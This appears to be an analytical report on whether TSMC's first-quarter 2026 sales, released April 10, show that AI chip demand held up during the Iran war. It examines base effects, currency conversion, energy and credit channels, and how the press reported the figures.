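# TSMC's first-quarter 2026 sales as a test of AI demand during the Iran war

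## TSMC's April 2026 sales report and the Iran war

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, meaning that it makes chips that other companies design. It makes most of the advanced processors that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so investors use its sales to gauge spending on AI. On April 10, 2026, almost six weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, TSMC reported that its revenue for January to March had risen 35 percent from a year earlier, and its revenue for March alone 45 percent. Bloomberg said in its headline that the war had failed to dent demand for AI chips. Whether the figures can support that conclusion depends on what TSMC sells, who buys it, and how long before each sale the customer decided to buy.

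### The company and its customers

TSMC has worked only as a foundry since it began in 1987. According to its annual report for 2025, it sells no chips under its own name and so never competes with its customers. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Its company profile lists 16 wafer factories, 11 of them in Taiwan. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the 2025 foundry market at 69.9 percent, according to Focus Taiwan. Samsung, the nearest rival, had 7.2 percent.

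TSMC's products range from car parts to phone processors and include AI chips. Leading-edge chips are those TSMC makes with its newest processes, here mainly the ones it calls 5-, 3- and 2-nanometer. An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI in data centers. TSMC counts graphics processors (GPUs), custom AI chips and the chips that control their memory as accelerators, but not ordinary central processors (CPUs). Its quarterly accounts include accelerators in a wider category, high-performance computing (HPC), which also covers CPUs, networking chips and PC chips. Most accelerators also need advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one unit. Heise online's *TSMC breaks one trillion Taiwan dollars for the first time* attributes about 85 percent of TSMC's revenue to making chips and most of the rest to packaging.

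The best-known customers are Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI accelerators, and Apple, which needs processors for its phones and computers. AMD competes with Nvidia, and Broadcom designs custom AI chips and networking chips. TSMC reports how much its largest customers bought but does not name them. Its annual report for 2024 gave only percentages, with 22 percent of revenue coming from the largest customer and 12 percent from the second largest. For 2025 it listed a "client A" that bought NT$726.9 billion (NT$ is the New Taiwan dollar), or 19 percent of revenue. Client A is almost certainly Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said in an interview that his company was now TSMC's top customer, according to a Taiwan News story that user nl reposted on the SemiWiki forum. The Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* also identifies client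 A as Nvidia. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said "We don't discuss that" when asked about the ranking for Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*.

Analysts expected Nvidia to provide about US$33 billion, or 22 percent, of TSMC's 2026 revenue, and Apple about US$27 billion, or 18 percent, according to MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026). Other customers would account for the remaining 60 percent or so. TSMC's total revenue therefore combines sales of AI chips with sales of many phone, PC and car chips.

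In April, investors worried about the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the chief cloud providers, which buy most AI chips for their data centers. They pay for the chips out of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines), and the four had set aside US$650 billion for AI in 2026. Much of that money reaches TSMC only through Nvidia or another chip designer. If a cloud provider had cut its budget in March, the designer would have had to change its own orders before TSMC sold fewer chips.

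### Why investors watch monthly sales

Most large technology companies publish their sales once a quarter, but Taiwan's securities law requires all listed companies there to publish each month's sales by the 10th of the following month, as Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data* explains. The newsletter rates these filings as the best leading indicator of world demand for AI computing, because Taiwanese companies work at every stage of the supply chain and chips come near its beginning. TSMC has to make a processor before another company can build it into a server for a cloud provider to use. Culpium also warns that the filings do not track inventory, and that a chip that has left the factory may sit in a warehouse.

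TSMC's April release was thus a routine filing, and its date had nothing to do with the war. By the same deadline, 1,038 Taiwanese companies outside finance had reported their March sales, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Revenues of all listed companies* (2026). Their combined revenue was 33.9 percent higher than in March 2025, although 386 of them had lower sales than a year earlier. TSMC's 45 percent growth was well above the combined rate, but Taiwanese companies as a group were also growing fast that month.

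In April 2026 investors used TSMC's sales to settle a worry about the Iran war's effect on AI, as they had in July 2025 with a worry about DeepSeek. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had cast doubt on whether Meta and Google needed to spend so much on data centers. TSMC's monthly sales for the second quarter of 2025 added up to NT$934 billion, above the consensus (the average of analysts' forecasts) of about NT$928 billion. Fortune (2025) reported the figures as part of a revival of confidence in AI companies.

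### The war, from February to December

The war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US allies in the region, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade went through the strait, along with a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), a main fuel for Taiwan's power stations. Fuel prices rose around the world.

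On April 8, two days before TSMC's release, the United States and Iran began a two-week ceasefire. Israel bombed Lebanon heavily the same day, and on April 9 Iran was still holding ships back from the strait. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on April 13. Even so, the ceasefire mostly held into the summer. The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war on June 17, and the blockade ended the next day. Fighting resumed on July 8, and the US reimposed the blockade on July 14.

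The conflict was still unresolved in December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that on December 4 Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. More tankers had come under attack in the strait, and US forces had redirected at least 163 vessels under the blockade. Oil was still moving, and the US military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months.

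The war began on February 28 and covered 32 of the 90 days in TSMC's first quarter, which ended on March 31. The March figure therefore covers a month of open fighting, while the 35 percent figure for the quarter is based mostly on sales from before the first strike. Neither figure covers the blockades or the months after the ceasefire collapsed.

### The release of April 10

TSMC (2026) reported net revenue of about NT$415.19 billion for March, 30.7 percent more than in February and 45.2 percent more than in March 2025. Revenue for January through March was NT$1,134.10 billion, 35.1 percent more than in the same period of 2025. Year-over-year growth can also be high because the earlier period was unusually weak, which economists call a base effect.

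In its April 10 report, TSMC named no customers or products, gave no figures for orders or profit, and did not explain the growth or mention AI or the war. The monthly sales figures are unaudited, according to a note in TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026). TSMC (2026) published earnings and a new forecast only on April 16, with its full results. On April 10, only journalists and analysts commented on why sales had risen or what they implied about the war.

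### What the press made of it

Bloomberg's story was more cautious than its headline. In *TSMC's sales beat estimates after war fails to dent demand*, Wu wrote that the 35 percent increase suggested AI chip demand "remained intact during the first weeks of war", and that the sales report "may help quell concerns" that a prolonged crisis would reduce demand for AI data centers and for gadgets like the iPhone. The headline presented this tentative inference as fact and left out the limit to the first weeks. Steady demand in the first weeks is also weak evidence about demand in a long war, which is what followed. Wu also described a doubt that had little to do with Iran, about whether Nvidia and TSMC could keep growing at their current rates.

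The story changed slightly as others reprinted it. The Taipei Times version said the report "might" help quell concerns. It also printed part of an analyst's opinion as plain narration. Wu's story quotes Charles Shum of Bloomberg Intelligence crediting "sustained strong demand" for the 3- and 5-nanometer processes used in AI accelerators and networking chips. The Taipei Times removed the quotation marks and didn't name Shum until four paragraphs later. A retelling on the investing site LongPort described the sales figures as "alleviating market concerns about the future of tech spending", with no "may" or "might". It also wrongly called this the first quarter in which TSMC's revenue had passed NT$1 trillion. The company had taken in NT$1.05 trillion in the last quarter of 2025, as TVBS News' *TSMC Posts Record Q1 2026 Revenue as AI Chip Demand Rises* (2026) noted. TVBS News attributed TSMC's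 growth "almost entirely" to AI chips, though nobody could have worked out that share from the release.

In *TSMC's first-quarter revenue surges as AI interest propels sales beyond market forecasts*, Reuters reporters Blanchard, Hung and Lee (2026) credited the growth to "unabated interest" in AI, while noting that TSMC had published its figures "without elaborating". They treated the war as a risk still to come, but did not say that it had left demand unharmed. The war was raising energy costs and threatening the supply of chipmaking materials, and analysts said this could force companies to delay investment in AI data centers. Reuters added this passage later. Its earlier text, which Newswav's *TSMC's Q1 revenue jumps 35% y/y, beats market forecasts* and Business Recorder both carried, goes straight from TSMC's forecast to the date of its full results, without mentioning the war in between.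 BNN Bloomberg (2026) also carried the longer text under the same title, so a reader could easily mistake the Reuters account for Bloomberg's own.

Blanchard and colleagues also reported some evidence on the other side. Over the previous 30 days, all during the war, analysts had raised their forecast of TSMC's revenue for April to June by 2.3 percent, to NT$1.2 trillion. Foxconn, the largest builder of Nvidia's servers, had reported a 30 percent rise in first-quarter sales. But the analysts raised their forecast because they expected "constrained capacity" for advanced AI chips, meaning a shortage. When a factory is already producing almost as much as it can, its sales depend on its capacity, and some customers could drop out of the queue without affecting revenue.

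Both agencies reported that TSMC had beaten forecasts, but the margin was small. Wu gave the consensus as NT$1.12 trillion. Reuters used an estimate of NT$1.125 trillion from 20 analysts, which TSMC exceeded by 0.8 percent. By April 10, TSMC had already published its January and February sales, which totaled NT$718.9 billion. If the analysts had taken those into account, they were expecting about NT$406 billion for March, and the actual figure was about NT$9 billion, or 2 percent, higher.

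Reporters disagreed on how the result compared with TSMC's own forecast. TSMC forecasts its revenue in US dollars, and in January it had predicted US$34.6 billion to US$35.8 billion for the quarter. Blanchard and colleagues converted the actual revenue to US$35.71 billion and called it in line with that range, while TVBS News arrived at US$35.9 billion and called it comfortably above the range. In *TSMC's Q1 sales hit fresh quarterly high*, Chang and Huang (2026) of the Taiwanese news agency CNA attributed the difference to the exchange rate. TSMC had based its forecast on NT$31.6 to the dollar, but for part of the quarter the rate was closer to NT$32, which raised revenue in Taiwan dollars.

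On any of these conversions, TSMC's sales finished near the top of the range it had announced six weeks before the war. We would expect this if the war had not affected demand, but also if customers had committed to their March chips before the first strike, or if the queue for advanced chips was long enough to hide some cancellations. The April reports used "demand" to cover iPhone buyers' decisions, Nvidia's chip orders and cloud providers' budgets for data centers not yet built, all of which are decided at very different times. Which of these kinds of demand could TSMC's March sales measure, and as of what date?

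## How the war could have reduced spending on AI data centers

On March 30, 2026, a month into the war, Melissa Otto of the data firm S&P Global Visible Alpha warned that expensive energy could force technology companies to cut their AI budgets. *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test* (Swift, 2026) cites an S&P Global estimate that the four big cloud providers planned to spend about US$635 billion on AI in 2026, up from US$383 billion in 2025. Otto thought persistently high oil prices could lead them to revise those plans in the first half of the year. None had signaled a cutback when she spoke.

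Her warning combined several effects of expensive energy, which makes data centers cost more to run, raises inflation and interest rates, and leaves households with less to spend. Others worried about data centers and investors in the Persian Gulf, or about building materials. These effects would have reached TSMC at very different speeds.

### Electricity

Few power stations burn oil, so the war affected electricity prices mainly through natural gas. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made LNG scarce, and the cost of running gas-fired plants often sets the price of all the power on a grid. The American Action Forum (2026), a US think tank, calculated that gas prices rose 62 percent in the European Union and 83 percent in Asia in the three weeks to March 16. In the war's second week, Fierce Network's *Iran conflict puts global data centers at risk* warned that higher gas prices could raise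 data centers' operating costs worldwide. The industry body techUK estimated that energy makes up as much as 60 percent of those costs, according to the trade publication Capacity.

However, operating costs leave out the servers and the building, which cost far more than the electricity at an AI data center. The research organization Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a typical American site with 1 gigawatt of Nvidia servers, spreading the purchase costs over the equipment's working life. Electricity's share of that cost depends on the model's assumptions that the servers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

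| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average power use | 1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 | 0.81 GW |
| Electricity per year | 0.81 GW × 8,760 hours | 7.1 billion kWh |
| Electricity bill | 7.1 billion kWh × 8.34 cents | US$0.59 billion |
| Total yearly cost | 1,000 MW × US$8.5 million | US$8.5 billion |
| Electricity's share | 0.59 ÷ 8.5 | 7 percent |
| Extra cost if power prices rise by half | 0.59 × 0.5 | US$0.30 billion, or 3.5 percent |

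The same percentages apply to a single server at the site. They depend on how long the servers last, which is uncertain. If the owner replaced the servers after three years, the site would cost about US$13 billion a year and the higher power price would add only 2 percent. If they lasted seven years, the site would cost US$7 billion a year and the higher power price would add about 4 percent.

A company that has already paid for its servers would not switch them off over a cost increase of this size. Sites still being planned are more vulnerable. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published on the day of TSMC's sales report, suggested that a 10 to 20 percent increase in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia, especially those of "neoclouds". Some of these newer, smaller cloud companies had shaky finances.

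Most AI data centers are in the United States, where natural gas did not become scarce. The country produces more gas than it uses, and it can export only as much LNG as its terminals can handle. Those terminals were running at 94 percent of their permitted maximum in March, so foreign buyers could not buy much more American gas. By late April, prices were 35 percent above their pre-war level in Europe and 51 percent above it in East Asia, but 9 percent below it in the United States, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *International LNG prices rise amid Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026).

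American gas stayed cheap even when prices abroad rose much further. The gas chapter of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for November reported that the European benchmark averaged US$28.51 per million British thermal units in October, two and a half times its February average, and that the Asian benchmark had risen slightly more. The EIA expected the US benchmark to average US$3.37 for the year, less than in 2025. The outlook's electricity chapter reported that the gas price for American power producers fell 9 percent in the second and third quarters.

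American electricity did become more expensive in some places. The October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put average wholesale prices for 2026 at 11 percent above those of 2025. In PJM, the grid region that includes northern Virginia's many data centers, the increase was 41 percent. The EIA attributed the higher prices mainly to a winter storm and a hot summer. Even if the data center in the example above paid the whole PJM increase, its yearly cost would rise by only about 3 percent. Holt Edwards of the law firm Bracewell (2026) told the Associated Press in March that the war was "certainly a contributing factor" in electricity prices, though probably not the main one. But gas was cheaper than a year earlier, so even a modest contribution is hard to see in the American figures.

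Europe and East Asia had less protection. Power prices there shouldn't rise by a larger percentage than gas prices, because gas is only one of the fuels used to generate power. If they had risen by the same percentage, the site in the example would have cost about 11 percent more to run by October, even starting from the low American power price. That increase is just inside the range that Epoch AI thought could stop projects. When TSMC reported in April, gas prices had risen only a third as much.

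Many data center operators also buy power on multi-year contracts. A fixed price protects a working data center until the contract ends, but a company planning a new site has to negotiate at current prices, and new sites create most orders for chips. Long contracts were therefore a weaker reason for confidence than cheap American gas.

### Borrowing and share prices

Cloud providers were borrowing record sums for data centers when the war began. On March 16, Fortune (2026) reported that bond yields had risen, making borrowing more expensive, because investors expected the war to cause inflation. Even in January, the economist Torsten Slok had wondered who would buy all the new debt. Some forecasts put 2026 sales of investment-grade bonds, those of borrowers with good credit ratings, at US$2.25 trillion.

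Higher interest rates raise the return that a data center must earn to be worth building. Falling share prices can have a similar effect, since they make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and encourage shareholders to object to heavy spending. Otto was more concerned that cuts in AI spending would bring down share prices.

For the largest companies, a moderate rise in interest rates costs little compared with their planned investment. Amazon borrowed US$37 billion in the US bond market in March. An extra percentage point of interest on that sum would cost US$370 million a year, while Amazon planned to invest about US$200 billion in 2026. The greater danger was that nobody would lend at all, which seemed possible for a few days in early March because bond sales slowed sharply around the world.

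Amazon's bond sale on March 10 eased that fear. Investors ordered about US$126 billion of bonds, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*, and the company sold more than the US$25 billion to US$30 billion it had first intended. The DESK's *US and Middle East bond issuance separated by Iran war* (2026) reported that a second sale, in euros, brought the total to more than US$55 billion. IFR, a financial news service, called it the largest corporate bond sale ever. But Slawomir Soroczynski, a fund manager at Crown Agents Investment Management, cautioned that Amazon's credit was too strong for its sale to represent the wider market.

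The evidence from other borrowers is mixed. Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon together raised more than US$80 billion in dollar bonds in the first quarter, according to Bloomberg's *AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw* (2026), but Oracle and Alphabet sold theirs before the war, so less than half of that money was raised during it. In the last week of March, investors withdrew more than US$5 billion from US high-grade debt, the most in almost a year. CoreWeave, a neocloud with a much weaker credit rating than Amazon's, still sold US$1.75 billion of junk bonds. It had just signed a new contract to supply computing power to Meta, which probably reassured its lenders.

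The cloud providers' earnings were another reason to expect little effect. Epoch AI argued that these companies' cash flows, together with a huge global bond market, would largely determine how fast the world built data centers. But the companies had already committed most of their cash. In June, the consultancy The Asia Group estimated in *AI & Data Centers* (2026) that the five largest technology companies would spend about 90 percent of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure that year. This left little to cover dividends, share buybacks or a bad quarter, and made the companies more dependent on lenders than their profits suggest.

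Lenders became more demanding, but the timing does not suggest that the war was the cause. In May, Alphabet could still borrow in one currency after another, and its total was approaching US$60 billion, according to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026). When Amazon sold another US$25 billion of bonds on July 7, orders were only 2.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.2 times in March. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had to pay about 0.2 percentage points of extra yield on its longest bonds. The sale took place during the summer lull, a day before the fighting resumed, and Amazon had already borrowed heavily that year. Bank of America called it the weakest such deal since one by Meta in October 2025, months before the war. Investors seem to have been tiring of the amount of AI debt.

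The fall in share prices did not last either. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 17 percent between March 30 and July 24.

### Gulf data centers and Gulf money

Iran's attacks damaged data centers within days of the war's start. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drones hit the Bahrain operation again in the following weeks, as Tom's Hardware reported, and fires and fire suppression systems added to the damage. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Its services in the region were still disrupted in September.

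These were ordinary cloud sites, not AI data centers, so the damage had little effect on demand for AI chips. Investors had more reason to worry about Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt AI cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle and other American partners, as the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location.

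Stargate UAE has a multiyear budget of US$30 billion. The four big cloud providers planned to spend about 21 times that amount in 2026 alone. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers. Companies could also have built elsewhere without paying much more. The research organization GovAI found in *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* that total costs were similar in the UAE and the United States, and that energy was cheaper in the United States. A move would still have taken time, since American projects face permit delays.

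Because of the war, officials by autumn expected to spread most of the campus across several sites in the UAE, some perhaps underground, and to add air defenses, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They expected the first phase to go ahead with some extra protection. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the cost or schedule, and G42 insisted that work was progressing as planned. In late October, the first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

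Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, also said that its plan for more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity was on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The article also reports that Humain was seeking an initial US$2.5 billion from investors, which gave it a reason to sound confident, so its statement is weaker evidence than a finished data center would be.

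Epoch AI considered the loss of Gulf money a bigger risk than the loss of data center sites in the Gulf. Gulf governments and their investment funds get much of their money from oil and gas, and before the war about 20 million barrels of oil a day went through the Strait of Hormuz. Pipelines that bypass it could carry only a little over 5 million. In March, Fierce Network had already suggested that investors in the region might reconsider their spending on data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic were especially exposed, because both were reportedly preparing to go public and hoped to raise billions from the Gulf.

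Epoch AI estimated that tens of billions of dollars a year flowed from the Gulf into AI, while worldwide capital spending on AI might soon exceed US$1 trillion. If the Gulf's share were US$50 billion, for example, losing all of it would remove 5 percent of that total. The loss would take time to reduce chip orders, because an AI company with less money from investors would first rent less computing power, and its cloud provider would then need fewer new servers.

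In an early sign of strain, Gulf borrowers sold fewer dollar bonds after the war began, The DESK reported. An analyst at the bank MUFG expected that sales might recover, as they had after past conflicts. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had said by March 12 that they did not plan to change their investment strategies. By early October, Middle Eastern oil exports were approaching pre-war levels and oil prices were still high, which makes a long interruption of Gulf investment less likely than it seemed in April.

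### Construction materials

Blanchard and colleagues reported in Reuters on April 10 that analysts were concerned supply disruption could delay data centers. Shortages of helium, chemicals, or power in Taiwan would have limited TSMC's output without reducing its customers' demand. But shortages at building sites could reduce demand, because a company can't use AI servers until it has a building with power.

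The war raised the prices of materials and fuel used to build data centers. On March 28 an Iranian strike shut down a large aluminum plant in Abu Dhabi, and repairs were expected to take up to a year. By late June, aluminum cost 20 to 30 percent more than a year earlier, partly because of the disruption in the Gulf, according to The Asia Group. Copper producers use sulfuric acid, and some of the sulfur for it comes through the Strait of Hormuz. Trucks and ships that carry building materials need diesel, which in the United States cost almost twice as much in early September as before the war. The Asia Group thought that the industry could manage any one of these increases, but that together they could slow investment over the medium term.

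It also cited a Bloomberg report from April that companies would delay or cancel about half of the data centers planned in the United States for 2026. The main cause was a shortage of transformers and switchgear, the equipment that connects a site to the grid, which can take three to five years to arrive. Builders would usually have had to order this equipment well before the war for a site due to open in 2026, so the war can explain little of the delays and cancellations.

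If the war adds to such delays, chipmakers will notice late. Builders put up the structure and connect the power before they install servers, so a delay in steel deliveries in March would not affect the need for chips until months later. Some buyers might still take their chips on time and store them, especially if they feared losing their place in the queue.

### Phones, PCs and household budgets

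Otto also worried that a 30 percent jump in energy prices would hurt consumers. People who pay more for fuel may keep an old phone or laptop for another year, and the makers of those devices would order fewer chips. This would lower TSMC's total revenue even if AI spending did not change. Apple was expected to provide 18 percent of TSMC's revenue, so a 10 percent cut in its orders would have reduced TSMC's sales by about 1.8 percent.

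The war could also reduce AI spending, though less directly, by making consumers poorer. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and advertisers tend to spend less when their customers do. The Asia Group also warned that families struggling with fuel, food and power bills might turn against data centers and press governments to restrict them.

By May, the war had cost the average American household more than US$300 through higher fuel prices, according to Brown University's Costs of War project. But the wider economy did not collapse. In July the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3 percent for 2026, and economists surveyed by The Wall Street Journal put the chance of a US recession within a year at 25 percent, down from 33 percent. The IMF partly credited AI investment with offsetting the oil shock, so growth figures could be strong even while phone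 and PC sales were weak.

### What could have reached TSMC by March 31

The war was only a month old when the quarter ended. Cloud providers usually announce changes to their annual budgets with their quarterly results, and the first results after the war began were due in late April. Higher power costs were therefore unlikely to have changed chip sales that quarter. The Gulf campus was still under review in September, and construction delays would have taken months to affect server orders.

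Only a credit freeze or a sudden drop in consumer spending could have acted quickly enough to reduce TSMC's March revenue. A neocloud that could not borrow might have tried to postpone its server purchases immediately, and a phone maker with unsold stock might have asked TSMC to hold back chips. But the worst of the slowdown in bond sales was over by March 10, at least for strong borrowers, and a fall in phone orders would have had to be large to be noticeable against growth of 45 percent. In either case, TSMC's March revenue would have fallen only if the customer could still change its order and no other customer wanted the capacity.

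## What the 35% and 45% growth figures measure

By the end of February, when the war had just begun, TSMC had taken in 63 percent of its first-quarter revenue, or NT$718.91 billion according to TSMC (2026). Any loss from the war would therefore have been in March revenue.

March made up little more than a third of the quarter, so the quarterly figure could have looked healthy even after a serious loss that month. Revenue for January and February together was 29.9 percent higher than a year earlier. With no year-on-year growth in March, the quarter would still have ended about 20 percent up. If the war had removed a tenth of March's revenue, the headlines would probably have been much the same, because TSMC would still have reported growth of 30 percent for the quarter and 31 percent for March.

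The March growth rate avoids this problem, but it depends just as much on TSMC's sales in March 2025, as became obvious a month later.

### Nearly equal sales, very different growth

On May 8, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$410.73 billion for April, only 1.1 percent less than in March, but year-over-year growth dropped from 45.2 percent to 17.5 percent. The table below combines TSMC's monthly figures for 2026 with those in its *2025 Monthly Revenue*.

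| Month | 2025 (NT$ billion) | 2026 (NT$ billion) | Year-over-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 293.3 | 401.3 | 36.8% |
| February | 260.0 | 317.7 | 22.2% |
| March | 286.0 | 415.2 | 45.2% |
| April | 349.6 | 410.7 | 17.5% |

Almost all of the drop in growth from March to April 2026 came from higher sales in April 2025 than in March 2025. April 2026 sales were 43.6 percent higher than those of March 2025, while March 2026 sales were only 18.8 percent higher than those of April 2025.

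The press still drew opposite conclusions from the two months. In April, Wu wrote that the sales figures suggested AI chip demand was intact. In May, *TSMC’s sales grow slowest in months even as AI buildout persists* (Wu, 2026) described April's growth as the slowest since October and a sign of how hard it might be to keep up the pace of the AI boom. It said that TSMC's revenue can fluctuate from month to month and that analysts expected growth of about 35 percent for the whole second quarter, but it did not mention that April 2025 had been an exceptional month.

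Revenue in April 2025 was 22 percent higher than in March 2025 and 11 percent above TSMC's previous monthly record. Tariffs probably explain part of the increase. President Donald Trump announced steep import duties on April 2, 2025, and companies stocked up in case he raised them further, according to AFP's *Taiwan's TSMC reports revenue surge in April* (2025). Trump had exempted semiconductors, but US officials were investigating whether to tax them too. TrendForce's *TSMC’s April Sales Hit Record on Tariff Rush* (2025) cites the same rush and growing demand for 3- and 5-nanometer chips.

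The rush may not explain all of the growth. On April 17, more than two weeks after Trump's announcement, TSMC (2025) said it had not yet seen customers change their behavior. Advanced chips also take months to make, so a rush that began on April 2 could only have sped up deliveries of chips already in production. Still, some customers may have started stocking up earlier in the year, and the buying seems to have continued. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC’s May Revenue Surges 40% in Sign of Resilient AI Demand* (2025) attributed strong May sales to stockpiling. TSMC's revenue then fell 18 percent in June 2025, as one would expect if customers had bought early.

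An earthquake that struck Taiwan on January 21, 2025 may have shifted some of TSMC's revenue from March to April, but it can explain little of the NT$64 billion difference between the two months. TSMC had to scrap wafers in production. TSMC (2025) warned that first-quarter revenue would be near the bottom of its forecast range of US$25 billion to US$25.8 billion, and promised to make up the lost production. But the quarter ended at US$25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of the range.

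Nor was March 2025 a weak month by the standards of its time, since revenue had grown 46.5 percent from March 2024. April 2025 was the unusual month of the two. A simple way to reduce the distortion is to add the months together. TSMC's revenue for March and April 2026 was 30.0 percent higher than for the same two months of 2025, while its revenue for January and February had grown 29.9 percent. By this measure, sales grew as fast in the first two months of the war as in the two months before it. The apparent surge in March and the apparent slump in April both disappear. (A weak June 2025 later had the opposite effect, helping to lift growth to 67.9 percent in June 2026, according to TSMC's *2026年每月營業額報告* (2026).)

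Most of the 30.7 percent rise from February to March in the April 10 report was a recovery from a poor February, rather than an acceleration after the war began. February revenue had fallen 20.8 percent from January. DIGITIMES's *TSMC February 2026 revenue climb on AI demand despite seasonal dip* (2026) treats that fall as seasonal, and TSMC's revenue had also dipped 11 percent in February 2025. March also has three more days than February, and revenue per day rose 18 percent. Total revenue in March was only 3.5 percent higher than in January.

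TSMC's monthly revenue fluctuates even without a holiday or a short month. In 2025 it rose 22 percent in April, fell 18 percent in June and rose 23 percent in July. A change of 20 or 30 percent in a single month may reflect little more than whether a large shipment fell just before or just after the end of the month.

### Taiwan dollars and US dollars

TSMC reports its monthly revenue in Taiwan dollars but does most of its business in US dollars. Anyone comparing its sales with its forecasts or its customers' spending has to convert between the two currencies, and three different totals for the first quarter soon circulated.

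The Taipei Times (2026) version of Bloomberg's story put the quarter's revenue at US$35.62 billion without stating an exchange rate. The rate was about NT$31.84 to the dollar if it converted the exact revenue, or about NT$31.72 if it converted the rounded NT$1.13 trillion it printed. Blanchard and colleagues at Reuters used NT$31.756 and got US$35.71 billion. TSMC itself reported US$35.90 billion on April 16.

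The press totals were lower because they converted all three months of sales at a recent exchange rate. The Taiwan dollar fell 2.28 percent in March, its steepest monthly drop since October 2022, as tension in the Middle East led investors to pull money out of Taiwan, Focus Taiwan reported. In January and February, a US dollar cost only about NT$31.5, according to FRED's *Taiwan Dollars to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate (EXTAUS)* (2026), so the later rate understated the US dollar value of those months' sales.

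TSMC's total corresponds to the average exchange rate over the quarter, which TSMC (2026) put at NT$31.59 to the US dollar. The Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2026) puts the March average at NT$31.87, and converting each month's revenue at that month's average rate gives a similar total of US$35.85 billion.

The highest and lowest totals differ by less than 1 percent because of currency conversion, but that was enough for reporters to disagree about whether TSMC had beaten its forecast range. Under TSMC's own conversion, revenue was US$0.1 billion above the top of the range, which the company described as "slightly ahead" of its forecast in *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

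The war made March's revenue look slightly better by weakening the Taiwan dollar. The average US dollar earned in March was worth 1.3 percent more Taiwan dollars than one earned in February. If TSMC's customers paid almost entirely in US dollars, this added about NT$5 billion to the month's revenue.

TSMC's first-quarter revenue grew 35.1 percent from a year earlier in Taiwan dollars but 40.6 percent in US dollars, because the Taiwan dollar strengthened over the year. In the first quarter of 2025, TSMC had revenue of NT$839.25 billion, or US$25.53 billion, which works out at NT$32.87 to the US dollar. A year later the average was NT$31.59, so each US dollar of sales brought in 3.9 percent fewer Taiwan dollars. Revenue in US dollars was 1.406 times as high as a year earlier, and multiplying that by 0.961 to adjust for the exchange rate gives 1.351, the headline growth of 35.1 percent.

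The US dollar figure is closer to the growth in customer spending. Neither figure measures growth in the number of chips sold, because revenue also rises when TSMC raises its prices or when its most expensive products make up a larger share of sales.

Analysts attributed the small decline in TSMC's revenue from March to April largely to a stronger Taiwan dollar, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC reports highest-ever April sales* (2026). Revenue fell 1.1 percent in Taiwan dollars and about 0.5 percent in US dollars at the Federal Reserve's monthly average exchange rates, so the currency explains a little over half of the decline.

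### What analysts expected in April

To detect an effect of the war, we would need to compare March's revenue with what TSMC would have sold in peacetime. Nobody can observe that, but a forecast can stand in for it. The analysts' forecasts used in the April reports are poorly suited to this because many of the analysts already knew about the war.

The estimate that TSMC beat by 0.8 percent is a weighted average of analysts' forecasts, compiled by the financial data company LSEG. LSEG gives more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts with a good record, and leaves out outdated forecasts. By April 10, the estimate probably depended mainly on forecasts made or updated after the war began. If analysts had lowered their forecasts because of the war, TSMC could have lost sales and still beaten the estimate.

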